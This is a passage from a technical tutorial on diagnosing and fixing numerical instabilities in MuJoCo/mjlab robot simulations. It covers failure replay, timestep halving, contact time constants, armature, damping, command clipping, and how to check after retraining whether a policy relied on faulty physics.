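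A replay should start close to the failure because tiny differences can grow quickly. In Gymnasium's inverted double pendulum, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that a rounding difference between two releases grew tenfold every 32 steps. At that rate, a single-precision rounding error of 10⁻⁷ would grow to 1 after about 220 steps. The researcher can also load the same state and commands into all 4,096 worlds and count the failures. If 4,000 worlds fail, the state is reliably unstable, but if only three fail, the outcome depends on rounding.

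Once the failure is reproducible, the researcher halves the timestep to 2.5 ms and runs eight physics steps per command instead of four, so that each command still lasts 20 ms. If the failure disappears, the original timestep was probably too long for some part of the model. Halving it once may not be enough, since the spring from the earlier sections is stable only below 2 ms.

Two settings can spoil this comparison. mjlab ignores a timestep in the robot's own XML file, so the researcher has to change it in the task's Python configuration. MuJoCo also raises each contact's time constant to at least twice the timestep. If the model specifies 5 ms, MuJoCo uses 10 ms at the original timestep but 5 ms after halving, which makes the contact four times as stiff. Setting the time constant to 10 ms for both runs avoids this.

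### Fixing the cause

The result of the replay helps to choose a remedy:

| What the replay shows | Likely cause | Remedies to try |
|---|---|---|
| Stable at a shorter timestep | A stiff contact, a high controller gain or a very light part | Shorter timestep, softer contact, lower gain, more armature or an implicit integrator |
| A joint speeds up under extreme commands | Commands or motor forces without realistic limits | Clip the commands, limit the forces or add damping |
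| Failure in the first physics step | Overlapping bodies or an invalid starting state | Correct the environment reset |
| Contact solver reaches its maximum iterations | Poor convergence | Allow more iterations |

Armature is extra inertia at a joint, such as that of a motor's spinning rotor. Suppose a finger joint has an inertia of 0.001 kg·m² and its controller acts as a spring of 100 N·m per radian. Its natural frequency is √(100/0.001) = 316 rad/s, so without damping the simulation is stable only with a timestep below 2/316 s, or 6.3 ms. An armature of 0.003 kg·m² makes the total inertia four times as large and doubles this limit to 12.6 ms. The added inertia should match the real motor's, or the simulated finger will respond too slowly.

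A simulation can also omit a real robot's armature by accident. Before version 1.3.0, mjlab's built-in actuators silently replaced the armature in the robot's file with zero unless the user set it again in Python. In this example, zero armature would make a 10 ms timestep unstable even though the robot's file was correct.

Damping calculated from the velocity at the start of a step can itself cause instability. When MuJoCo 3.1.0 added a damping setting for position servos, its developers recommended in the changelog using it with one of the implicit integrators, which account for how forces change during the step. One of these, `implicitfast`, leaves out some rotational terms to save time. Release notes republished by PyUp recommend it for all new models.

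Command limits help only if they apply to the value that reaches the motor. mjlab 1.3.0 added an option to clip actions after scaling, so that a large scale factor can't push them past the limit. The researcher should change one setting at a time and repeat the replay after each change, because combined fixes can hide the cause and make the simulation slower or less realistic than necessary.

### Retraining and comparing

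A successful replay shows that the change fixes one failure. To check whether it fixes others, the researcher retrains the policy with several random seeds and measures the failure rate again. If N million control steps pass without a failure, and failures are independent, the true rate is below about 3/N per million with 95% confidence. Five million grasping steps without a failure would put the rate below about 0.6 per million, compared with 18 before the fix. Failures often come in clusters, so a longer run is safer.

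Similar returns before and after the fix do not prove that the original physics was harmless. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave Acrobot agents an extra reward based on an energy formula. A formula from a model with a 100% mass error worked about as well as the correct one, which suggests that learning can tolerate a large physical error that the results don't reveal.

The old policy is therefore worth running in the corrected simulator without retraining. If its success rate stays at, say, 80%, it did not depend on the fault. If the rate drops to 30% while the retrained policy reaches 80%, the old policy may have exploited the error, or it may just be sensitive to any change in physics. Testing it in the original simulator with the cube's friction changed by 5% helps distinguish these two explanations. If it still succeeds with the new friction but fails after the numerical fix, it probably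 relied on the faulty physics.
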